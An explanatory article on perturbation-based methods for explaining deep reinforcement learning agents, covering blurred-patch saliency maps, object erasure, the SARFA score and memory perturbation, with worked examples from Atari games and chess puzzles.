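# Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents by perturbation: saliency maps, counterfactual images and state masks

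## What it means to explain an agent by perturbing it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards for how well it does, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network, often with millions of weights, and nobody can tell by reading those weights why it moved left at a given moment. One family of methods for finding out uses perturbation, which means deliberately changing an input or an action to see what depends on it. A researcher takes a trained agent (the target agent), keeps its weights fixed, makes such a change, and measures how much the agent's decisions or reward shift. If hiding the ball in a video game makes the agent steer its paddle differently, the ball mattered to that move.

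Much of this research uses games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The games run fast on a modern computer, and a person watching can usually tell what a sensible player would do next.

### The agent loop and its vocabulary

Pong, a table-tennis game, is the simplest of them. The agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The agent wins a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, which documents the standard research version, a frame is 210 by 160 pixels in three colour channels (100,800 numbers) and there are six actions. In effect, the agent can move its paddle up, move it down or keep it still.

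At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The game then advances and returns a reward and the next observation. The observation differs from the game state, which is the set of underlying variables from which the game draws the screen, such as the positions of the ball and paddles, the ball's velocity, and the score. A single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so many agents receive a stack of the last few frames as one observation.

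The agent's aim is the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a point that the agent will win in 20 steps counts for $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, now.

The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, maps each observation $s$ to probabilities over actions $a$. A network usually first produces a raw score for each action, the logit $z_a$, and then turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter.

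Three more quantities measure how good things look for the agent. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define them as follows:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a, \pi], \quad V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)}[Q^\pi(s,a)], \quad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The Q-value is the return to expect from taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. The value function $V$ averages the Q-values over the actions that the policy might take, and so rates the state as a whole. The advantage $A$ is what remains of the Q-value after subtracting the worth of the state: how much better or worse this action is than the policy's average. Some invented numbers for a moment in Pong when the ball is rising towards the agent's side:

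| Action | Logit | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| Stay | 1 | 0.24 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Down | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.47 |

The value of the state here is 0.67 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.50 + 0.09 × 0.20, about 0.67.

Agents differ in which of these numbers they output. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, on raw pixels. A DQN outputs a Q-value for every action, and the agent normally takes the action with the largest Q-value. An actor-critic agent outputs a policy (the actor) and an estimate of $V$ (the critic).

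### Gradient saliency, the earlier tool

A saliency map is a heatmap that gives each region of an observation a score for its influence on the output. The first such maps for deep agents came from calculus, by way of image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the easy case of a classifier that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is nothing like linear overall, but close to one particular image $I_0$ it behaves roughly as if it were:

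$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. The saliency map is the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. The whole map takes only one backward pass through the network, so the method needs very little compute.

To apply this to agents, Wang and colleagues replaced the class score with the agent's own outputs. Their network had separate branches for value and advantage, so they could draw two maps of each frame, $|\nabla_s \hat{V}(s)|$ for the value and $|\nabla_s \hat{A}(s, a^*)|$ for the advantage of the best action $a^*$. This method is usually called Jacobian saliency, after the matrix of derivatives of a function with several outputs. In Enduro, a car-racing game, the value map lit up the road, the horizon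 where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage map stayed almost dark while the road ahead was empty and lit up when a car was immediately in front. These maps show only two moments of one game, and the link to collisions is the researchers' interpretation. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) later examined whether such interpretations of saliency maps hold when the game itself is changed. In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Baram and Mannor built Jacobian maps into a viewer for DQNs, where a user could click on a moment of play and see the frame with its map.

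Jacobian saliency maps were hard to read. A derivative measures the effect of a vanishingly small change, treating each pixel as free to change independently. The combination of pixel changes that changes the output most is therefore typically a scatter of faint specks that no game would display. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) hypothesized that Jacobian maps are poor because following the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so the changes it picks out can lack physical meaning. Their evidence that a different method does better was primarily a side-by-side picture.

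A second weakness is that the derivative measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose an output equals the brightness of one pixel, up to a ceiling of 0.5, and the pixel is at full brightness, 1. A tiny change to the pixel does not affect the output, so the derivative is zero and the map marks the pixel as irrelevant, even though turning the pixel off would lower the output from 0.5 to 0.

### Taking information away

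Perturbation methods make the larger change and observe its effect. Greydanus and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that outputs +1 if a picture contains a robin and −1 if it does not. Removing the information in the part of the picture with the robin should change the output, and removing it elsewhere should not. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where some factor is present with an otherwise similar case where it is absent. They found 26 existing explanation methods that simulate removing features in this way, and sorted them by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence. Researchers studying agents can also perturb an action instead of an input, so it is more convenient to sort methods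 for agents by what they change, what they put in its place, and which output they compare.

A perturbation can change a small patch of the frame, an object such as a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, or the whole frame at once, through an observation mask that gives every pixel a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep). It can also change the agent's action at some moment and leave the observation alone. The results depend a good deal on whether changes are made separately or together. Suppose an agent receives four stacked frames and can work out the ball's path from any three of them. Hiding the ball in any single frame doesn't change what the agent does, so testing one frame at a time gives the ball a score of zero in every frame, although the agent could not play without it.

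A network's input must have a value for every pixel, so researchers can remove part of a frame only by replacing it with something else. A grey square adds a new colour and four new edges, and Greydanus and colleagues point out that it might even raise a classifier's confidence that a picture contains an elephant. They blur the region instead for that reason. Painting over the ball in Pong with the background colour also gives the agent information, because the screen has no ball between points. If the altered frame is unlike anything the agent met in training (an off-distribution input), the agent's response may mean little. Covert and colleagues argue that the only kind of removal consistent with the axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values the missing part could plausibly have had, given everything still visible. For a game frame, that would mean redrawing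 the ball everywhere it might have been and weighting each output by how likely that position is. In practice researchers approximate this average, and their approximations differ enough to change the saliency map. When researchers remove an action, they commonly replace it with a random one.

The output compared can be the logits, the critic's value, the Q-value of the chosen action, or the reward at the end of the game. The Enduro maps suggest how much this choice matters. A patch over the score display would probably change the estimated value but not the steering, so whether the score counts as important would depend on which output is compared.

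### Why this action, and why this result

An action-level explanation identifies the parts of the observation that drove the agent's choice of action at one moment. Using the final reward instead changes the question as well as the measurement, because a reward-level explanation identifies the critical time steps in a whole game, where replacing the agent's action would change the final reward considerably.

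A perturbation can show which parts of a frame influence an agent's action even when that action cannot affect the outcome. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that had learned a "kill shot", a return that the computer opponent could not reach. In the frames after such a shot, their saliency maps centred on the ball, although, as they note, neither paddle could by then alter the outcome. In *EDGE* (2021), Guo, Wu and colleagues criticised the methods of the time because they could interpret how an agent determines its moves but not how much a move mattered to a game's final result. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) built StateMask to fill this gap. It learns at which moments random actions can replace the agent's own with little effect on the final reward.

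Scoring a patch for its effect on one action also takes less computation than scoring a moment for its effect on the reward. To score a patch, a researcher runs the network twice on a single frame, with and without the change. Scoring a moment requires playing the game to its end after the substitution, and doing so many times if chance plays a part. Estimating the effect from recordings of past games takes less computation, but the estimate then depends on what those recordings contain.

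Recent surveys make the same distinction under other names. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) distinguishes feature-level methods, which pick out parts of the observation, from state-level methods, which pick out steps of a game. Its other two classes cover the influence of training data and models that are interpretable by design. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), whose literature search stops at 2024, sorts works by what they explain. It counts 176 on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of play. Saulières attributes the neglect of sequences to the influence of research on classifiers, which have no sequences to explain. Of the 32 works on saliency maps in the survey's count, 15 use attention mechanisms (parts of the network that weight regions of the image), 10 use perturbation and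 7 use gradients. Another five works generate counterfactual states, which are altered observations in which the agent would choose a different action.

### What an agent adds to the difficulty

Unlike a classifier's label, an agent's action helps determine its later observations. If a perturbation makes a Pong agent move down instead of up while the ball is still half a court away, the saliency map will show a changed decision, but the agent has time to correct itself and may lose nothing. The same mistake loses a point when the ball is near the paddle. *ASAP* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2023) criticises the methods that reinforcement learning adopted from the rest of machine learning for not focusing on the short-term and long-term consequences of actions.

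The outputs are also harder to interpret than a class score, because a Q-value combines the value of the state with the value of the action, and the first can be much larger than the second. After training an agent on Seaquest, a submarine game, Wang and colleagues found an average state value of about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best action was roughly 0.04. Suppose the top two Q-values are 15.00 and 14.96. A perturbation that lowers both by 1 doesn't change the agent's choice, but one that shifts them only slightly, to 14.97 and 14.98, reverses it. A map of raw changes in Q-values would therefore highlight whatever makes the agent's prospects better or worse, and could miss what determines which action it chooses.

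Small visual details can have large effects. In Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the submarine has picked up a diver. Surfacing with a diver on board refills the air supply, but surfacing without one loses a life. Zahavy and colleagues use this case to show that nearly identical frames can require opposite actions. A perturbation that is too coarse, or that leaves those pixels intact, will therefore miss the most important detail.

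The Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues examined received one frame at a time and carried information forward in an LSTM, a layer whose internal numbers persist from step to step. Hiding the ball in the current frame doesn't erase what the network has already stored about its path, so a weak response could mean either that the ball is unimportant or that the agent already has the information it needs. To test the memory directly, they reduced the stored numbers by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. This could mean that the agent relies on memory at that moment, but they concede that the policy may just be most sensitive then to any disturbance.

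## Blurring patches of the frame

The method Greydanus and colleagues published in 2018 blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network again and measures how much the outputs change. Repeating this across the whole frame produces a saliency map. Saulières lists three later works based on the method, and *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) calls it Noise Sensitivity.

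The researchers trained actor-critic agents with A3C, an algorithm that plays many copies of a game in parallel, for 40 million frames per game. Preprocessing converts each frame to greyscale, halves its resolution, crops it to 80 by 80 pixels and scales the brightness to between 0 and 1. The frame then passes through four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and an LSTM with 256 units. The last layer outputs one logit per action and one value estimate.

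### From a blur to a map

Call the current frame $I_t$. To perturb it around the pixel $(i,j)$, the method mixes the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

$$I'_t = (1 - m) \odot I_t + m \odot B_t$$

Here $I'_t$ is the perturbed frame, $B_t$ is the whole frame after a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel and forms a bell-shaped bump centred on $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.

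If a pixel has brightness 0.9 in the real frame and 0.4 in the blurred copy, it becomes 0.4 at the centre of the bump, where the mask is about 1. Five pixels from the centre, the mask is 0.61 and the same pixel would become 0.9 × 0.39 + 0.4 × 0.61, or about 0.60. Fifteen pixels away, the mask is about 0.01 and the pixel would hardly change. Because the blur fades out gradually, it avoids the hard edges that a grey square would add.

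Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as adding spatial uncertainty, because it spreads out the ball's pixels and gives the policy less information about where the ball is. That description understates the effect on very small objects. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels leaves a single bright pixel with $1/(2\pi \cdot 3^2)$, or under 2%, of its contrast with the background. A ball one or two pixels across almost disappears, so the earlier worry about painting over the ball applies here too. Blurring doesn't change flat areas, so the interior of a large patch of uniform colour will score zero however much the agent depends on its shade.

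The score for $(i,j)$ is half the squared change in the logits, written $\pi_u$:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

$I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to the present, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with a blur in the last frame only. The re-implementation in the software library xaitk-saliency, *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, passes each blurred frame to the network together with the agent's unaltered memory from the previous step. The map therefore shows what the agent takes from the current frame, given what it already remembers.

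The critic gets a map of its own from the matching score:

$$S_{V^\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V^\pi(I_{1:t}) - V^\pi(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

Both scores are closely related to the gradient. The change in the logits approximates their slope in one direction, from the real frame towards the blurred one, whereas a Jacobian map covers changes in every direction.

Scoring all 6,400 pixels would take 6,400 runs of the network per frame. The researchers score only every fifth pixel in each direction, a 16 by 16 grid, so a frame takes 256 runs plus one on the unaltered original. Each run produces both the logits and the value, so the same runs can be used for both maps. The software then stretches each grid of scores to the size of the screen and adds it to a colour channel, blue for the actor and red for the critic.

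The brightness of the colours is a display choice. The notebook that Greydanus and colleagues released to compare their maps with Jacobian ones multiplies the actor's map by 200 and the critic's by 100, while the multipliers for the Jacobian maps are 1 and 15. A bright red patch next to a dim blue one is therefore not evidence that the critic depends on that spot more than the actor does.

### What the logit score measures

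Suppose an agent has three actions and the logits for the real frame are (2.0, 0.5, 0.1). Blurring patch A changes them to (1.2, 0.9, 0.1). The differences are 0.8, −0.4 and 0, their squares add up to 0.80, and the score is half that, 0.40. Blurring patch B adds 1 to all three original logits, so the score is 1.5.

| Frame | Logits | Action probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.73, 0.16, 0.11 | – |
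| Patch A blurred | 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.48, 0.36, 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Patch B blurred | 3.0, 1.5, 1.1 | 0.73, 0.16, 0.11 | 1.50 |

Blurring patch A cuts the probability of the most likely action from 0.73 to 0.48. Blurring patch B shifts all the logits equally, which leaves the policy unchanged, yet patch B comes out almost four times as bright. The score measures how much the network's raw outputs change, and they can change a lot while the policy stays the same. Training does not directly constrain the common level of the actor's logits, because that level never affects the action probabilities. How often a blur shifts all the logits together depends on the agent.

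Either of two simple changes fixes this. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring gives patch A a score of 0.37 and patch B a score of 0. Comparing probabilities instead of logits gives patch A a score of about 0.05 and patch B a score of 0. Greydanus and colleagues considered using probabilities but preferred logits because they produced sharper maps.

Even without a common shift, the score can misrepresent how much a blur affects the agent's choice. If the logits go from (10, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0), the score is 2, but the probability of the most likely action falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9993. If they go from (0.1, 0, 0) to (0, 0.1, 0), the score is only 0.01, but the most likely action changes. Squaring also discards the sign, so the map cannot show whether a patch supported or opposed the action taken. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*,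 add that the score combines the changes over all actions, so the map can highlight a region because it matters to a different move from the one being explained.

### What the researchers read off the maps

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each. Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent over 95% of the time, often with a kill shot. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the court and then aimed for the top, but they changed their minds after seeing the saliency maps. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They suggest that because the ball and the opponent move deterministically, the agent needs little information from each frame and can win the point with a precise series of actions. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted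 to that particular opponent.

The ball may also have stayed dark because the agent's memory already held the ball's path, but later work on similar agents favours the original reading. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) converted another Pong agent with a memory into a finite-state machine, a diagram with a limited number of memory states and one action for each. This agent also won its points with a kill shot. After the diagram was simplified, the screen affected what came next at only one place, which the agent passed once per point. A gradient-based map of that decision highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, but the agent was only responding to a minute difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When the researchers deleted all the branches except one, the agent played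 a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen and still scored the maximum of 21.

That result supports the claim about determinism, but it also gives a reason to distrust saliency maps, since anyone who saw the ball light up would have assumed that the agent was tracking it. The result comes from a deterministic version of the game, where a fixed sequence of actions can work. Kill shots are not unique to agents with a memory. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that standard DQN agents also perfect one after a few million training steps.

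Other Pong agents depend on the opponent in a way that saliency maps can easily miss. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) drew maps for agents that receive four stacked frames. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing, the agents dropped to the level of random play. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 99%, and the agents apparently relied on the paddle. The maps marked the paddle but did not indicate that the agents couldn't manage with the ball alone.

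In Space Invaders, it was unclear whether the agent sprayed shots at clusters of aliens or aimed at individual ones. The actor's map settled on one alien, the ship fired at it, and the critic's map then highlighted the same alien, apparently in anticipation of the reward. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent aims. The actor's map is the stronger evidence for this. Once a shot is heading for an alien, that alien predicts a reward, so the critic would highlight it whether or not the agent had aimed.

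Strong Breakout agents often tunnel by sending the ball at one part of the wall until it breaks through and bounces along the top, knocking out bricks quickly. The critic's map was almost blank in one frame, but 20 frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. The researchers had expected likely tunnel sites to stand out from early in the game, and they describe the change as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. xaitk-saliency ran the same trained agent through its own code and also found that holes in the wall strongly affected the critic. That confirms the map but adds little support for the interpretation, because a hole raises the expected reward even if the agent made it by accident. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* later tested the tunnelling claim by changing the game.

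To see how agents change with training, Greydanus and colleagues saved a copy of each agent every ten million training frames and drew saliency maps for each copy. In Breakout, the early maps were diffuse, and the critic's maps later concentrated on the tunnel. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents focused on the shield in front of the ship, and fully trained agents focused on targets. Every copy saw the same frames, taken from games that the fully trained agent had played. This makes the maps directly comparable, but a half-trained agent may seldom reach such positions in its own games, so its reactions to them may not be typical.

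The maps were perhaps most useful for agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors, whose appearance changes as Ms. Pac-Man eats the dots, and the researchers think the agents used this to track her position. The maps showed no response to the ghosts, which the agents failed to avoid. The researchers then checked the game's rules and found that being caught by a ghost scores zero. An agent does lose the points it would have earned by surviving, but that loss comes later and is harder to learn from. In Enduro, the map showed a weak agent responding to the distant mountains and not to the car it was about to meet.

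Most of these interpretations depend on someone spotting a pattern in a handful of frames. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this is prone to storytelling after the fact. They instead add up the saliency of each object's pixels, average the totals over 50 frames and compare them with behaviour. In Breakout, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents from two DQN-type algorithms, against about 20% for agents from two actor-critic algorithms. Recolouring the bricks ruined the DQN-type agents' scores and left the others' roughly unchanged. These maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network's layers, but the blur also showed the DQN-type agents' emphasis on the bricks.

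### The hint-pixel experiment

Greydanus and colleagues ran one experiment in which they knew beforehand what a correct saliency map should show. They encoded a strong "expert" agent's most probable action in a few pixels at the top of each frame, with one pixel for each action and only the chosen one lit. They then used supervised learning to train new agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. An agent could succeed by using only the hint pixels and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way, but their hint pixels held random values, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

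In Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, the maps highlighted the hint pixels for the overfit agents but not for the control agents. The control agents make this a good test because their frames also had specks in the same place. A method that only marks small, high-contrast details would have highlighted the specks for both kinds of agent. In an earlier workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues say that one aim was to check the maps in a more controlled setting, and they call the example "contrived".

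The experiment is also an easy case, because the hint always sits in the same place, carries the whole answer and disappears when blurred. The hint is new in every frame, so the agent's memory is a poor substitute for it, whereas in Pong memory may well make up for a hidden ball. The experiment tests only whether a map can locate the information an agent uses, so it doesn't directly support claims about what the agent does with that information, such as luring, aiming or tunnelling.

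It is also not fully known what the overfit agents relied on. In some frames their maps highlighted the ball along with the hints, which could mean that the agents used both or that the maps were partly wrong. Giving these agents false hints during play and measuring how far their scores fell would have shown how much they depended on the hints. This test is still possible because Greydanus (2017) released the trained agents, including the overfit ones, in *visualize atari*. The researchers also used two of the Breakout agents in a survey of students.

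### Perturbing the agent's memory

The blur affects only the current frame, so Greydanus and colleagues perturbed the agent's memory separately, by shrinking the LSTM's cell state, a vector of stored numbers, by 1%. This slightly weakens the memory relative to the incoming image. Blurring the vector would make no sense, because neighbouring numbers in it have no spatial relation to each other. The same saliency score, applied to this perturbation, gives one number per time step rather than a map. In Pong and Breakout, the score peaked just before the ball met the paddle, but the role of memory in Space Invaders was less clear.

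Shrinking the vector that encodes the image by 1% as well, and comparing the two scores, could settle the authors' doubt about whether that peak reflects memory or a general sensitivity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the memory score rises from 0.01 to 0.04 as the ball arrives. If the image score rises from 0.02 to 0.08 over the same frames, both have quadrupled, and the peak is not specific to memory. A change of 1% is also small enough to behave much like a derivative, so it can miss a dependence that only a larger change would expose.

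The researchers expected that understanding memory would require other tools, and three of the four soon built one. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) trained small networks to compress an agent's memory and image features into codes containing only −1, 0 and 1, then inserted these networks into the agent. They recorded which codes followed which during play and merged equivalent ones to produce the kind of finite-state machine that Danesh and colleagues later refined.

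For a new Pong agent, the smallest machine had three memory states and ten kinds of observation. This agent needed no memory to play, because each kind of observation always led to the same state, and so to the same action, whatever had come before. A Bowling agent ignored the screen and repeated a fixed sequence of actions. Agents for Breakout and Space Invaders used both memory and the screen.

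These agents had a different type of memory layer, so the Pong result does not directly contradict the earlier peak, but it does make the authors' doubt look well founded. The machines are also more trustworthy for some games than others. They matched the original agents' scores in Pong and Bowling, but in Breakout the best machine scored 423 points and the agent 773. Koul and colleagues traced the shortfall to rare moments that the codes reproduced badly, such as when the agent has cleared the first wall and must press the fire button to continue.

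## Scoring what matters for one action

Changing a region of the observation can greatly change an agent's outputs even if the region has little to do with the action the agent took. In a chess example from Puri and colleagues, White moves a bishop to b6 (Bb6), where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen has no part in the plan, but removing it makes White's position far worse whatever White plays, so the squared-change scores that Greydanus and colleagues use mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn on c6, because removing it makes another bishop move, Bb4, more attractive, although the value of Bb6 stays the same.

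### Erasing whole objects

An earlier method already tied the score to a single action. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, erase whole objects instead of blurring patches. They find the objects by template matching: a program slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the frame and computes at each position how similar the two are. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper, chose a similarity measure that subtracts the average brightness first, so that a patch doesn't match merely because it is bright. The method then paints each object over with the background colour and runs the network again. The object's score is the fall in the Q-value of the chosen action:

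$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s_o$ is the frame without the object. Suppose the agent in Ms. Pac-Man moves right with a Q-value of 12. If erasing a pellet lowers the Q-value to 11.5, the pellet scores +0.5. If erasing a ghost raises it to 14, the ghost scores −2. Iyer and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad". Squaring the difference would remove this distinction. The labels describe the network's prediction, which may be wrong about how the object will affect the agent's reward.

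The resulting map shows things that people have names for, and it takes little computation. Iyer and colleagues count two runs of the network per object, but the unaltered frame needs only one run. A dozen objects would therefore take 13 runs, compared with 257 for the blur. Painting over objects with background also suits this game. Pellets disappear when Ms. Pac-Man eats them, so a maze with one pellet missing is often a frame the game could show.

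This method requires someone to know in advance what the objects are. Li and colleagues made the templates by hand for each of five Atari games, and anything without a template gets no score. The half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that responded to the corridors would have been hard to diagnose this way, because few people would think to make a template of a corridor.

The score also doesn't separate what matters for the action from what matters for the state as a whole. Removing White's queen lowers the Q-value of Bb6, so the queen gets a high score, but it would get a similar score for almost any other move.

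### Specificity and relevance

Puri and colleagues wanted a score that would leave out both the queen and the pawn, so they developed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). It works with any perturbation of the observation, such as removing a chess piece or blurring a patch, and needs only the agent's Q-values before and after the perturbation.

Specificity measures how far the chosen action $\hat{a}$ falls relative to the alternatives. SARFA turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and takes the drop:

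$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat{a}) - P(s',\hat{a})$$

$s'$ is the perturbed state, and the sums include only actions that are legal in both states. An equal drop in every Q-value leaves $\Delta p$ at zero, so the queen is no longer scored as important to the action.

Relevance concerns the actions the agent did not choose. SARFA leaves out $\hat{a}$, applies a softmax to the remaining Q-values, and measures how much the perturbation reshuffles them:

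$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a' \neq \hat{a}} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat{a}} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical and has no upper limit in general. SARFA converts it into a similarity $K$ that runs from 1 (no reshuffling) down towards 0, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

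$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. Puri and colleagues intend $K$ to lower the score of the c6 pawn. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) explain in the paper's accompanying walkthrough, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, that removing the pawn lowers the relative value of Bb6 only because Bb4 improves.

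Suppose the three logits from the blur example, (2.0, 0.5, 0.1), were Q-values. The perturbation that changes them to (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) lowers the probability of the chosen action from 0.73 to 0.48, so $\Delta p$ is about 0.25. The relative probabilities of the other two actions change from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.69 and 0.31. This is a small divergence of 0.018, so $K$ is 0.98 and the score is 0.39. The table compares this perturbation with three others.

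| Effect of the perturbation | New Q-values | Fall in chosen Q-value | Half the squared change | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action gets worse | 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| All actions get worse | 1.0, −0.5, −0.9 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other two swap values | 2.0, 0.1, 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 |
| One rival improves | 2.0, 2.0, 0.1 | 0 | 1.13 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

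SARFA correctly scores the middle two rows zero, because neither perturbation affects how the chosen action compares with the rest. The last row is the pawn's case, where the chosen action keeps its value and another action's value catches up. It should score low, but it scores slightly higher than the first row.

This is because a harmonic mean depends mostly on its smaller part, here $\Delta p$. For a $\Delta p$ of 0.25, $K$ would have to fall from 1 to about 0.17 to halve the score, which takes a divergence of 5. With the other two actions starting at 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence can't exceed 0.91. It can be larger in a chess position with dozens of legal moves, because a move that starts with a tiny probability can become the most likely of the other moves. The relevance term therefore has a strong effect in some positions and almost none in others.

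The formula also gives a negative number if a perturbation makes the chosen action look better, although Puri and colleagues define the score as lying between 0 and 1. Software has to set negative scores to zero or treat them separately. SARFA is designed to find what supports an action and has no counterpart to the "bad" objects of Iyer and colleagues.

### Is the pawn really irrelevant?

The pawn arguably deserves a high score. If removing it made Bb4 better than Bb6, the agent would switch moves, so the pawn would be part of the reason it plays Bb6 rather than Bb4. Whether that counts as a reason for Bb6 depends on the question, since the knight explains what makes Bb6 work and the pawn explains why the agent rejected Bb4. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that people usually want to know why an agent rejected the alternatives, and they build their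 method around the contrast between those alternatives and the chosen action.

In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) raise a related complaint. A map for the chosen action shows where the important features are, but not what each one makes the agent do. They instead score every feature for every action and label each feature with the action it favours most. A pellet to the north might get the label "go north". They then combine the labels by vote to predict an action, and count how often the prediction matches the agent's actual action. This makes the explanation testable. In their experiments on Atari games, perturbation methods reproduced the agents' actions better than the alternatives.

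Chen and colleagues noticed that food and ghosts far from Pac-Man could receive very high scores, so they give more influence to features the agent can reach soon. This makes the explanation more believable to a person who knows the game. It could also make the explanation less accurate, because a Q-value includes future rewards and the network may well respond to something on the far side of the maze.

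### Chess, Go and Atari

Puri and colleagues made most of their comparisons in chess, because an expert can say which pieces a good move depends on. They took 100 puzzles with a single correct move each and asked three players rated above 2200, roughly master strength, to mark the pieces that mattered for that move. A majority vote settled disagreements. Each method then scored every piece on the board by its importance to the correct move.

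The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SARFA reached 0.92 and beat both the squared-change score and the fall in Q-value. The full formula also beat $\Delta p$ alone, $K$ alone, and their average, geometric mean and minimum. So the relevance term helps in chess, though this result doesn't show whether it helps when there are only three actions.

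To test robustness, the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each puzzle and computed the maps again. The AUC was still 0.92, whether the experts or SARFA had judged the piece unimportant. The unchanged average rules out a general collapse, though individual maps may still have changed.

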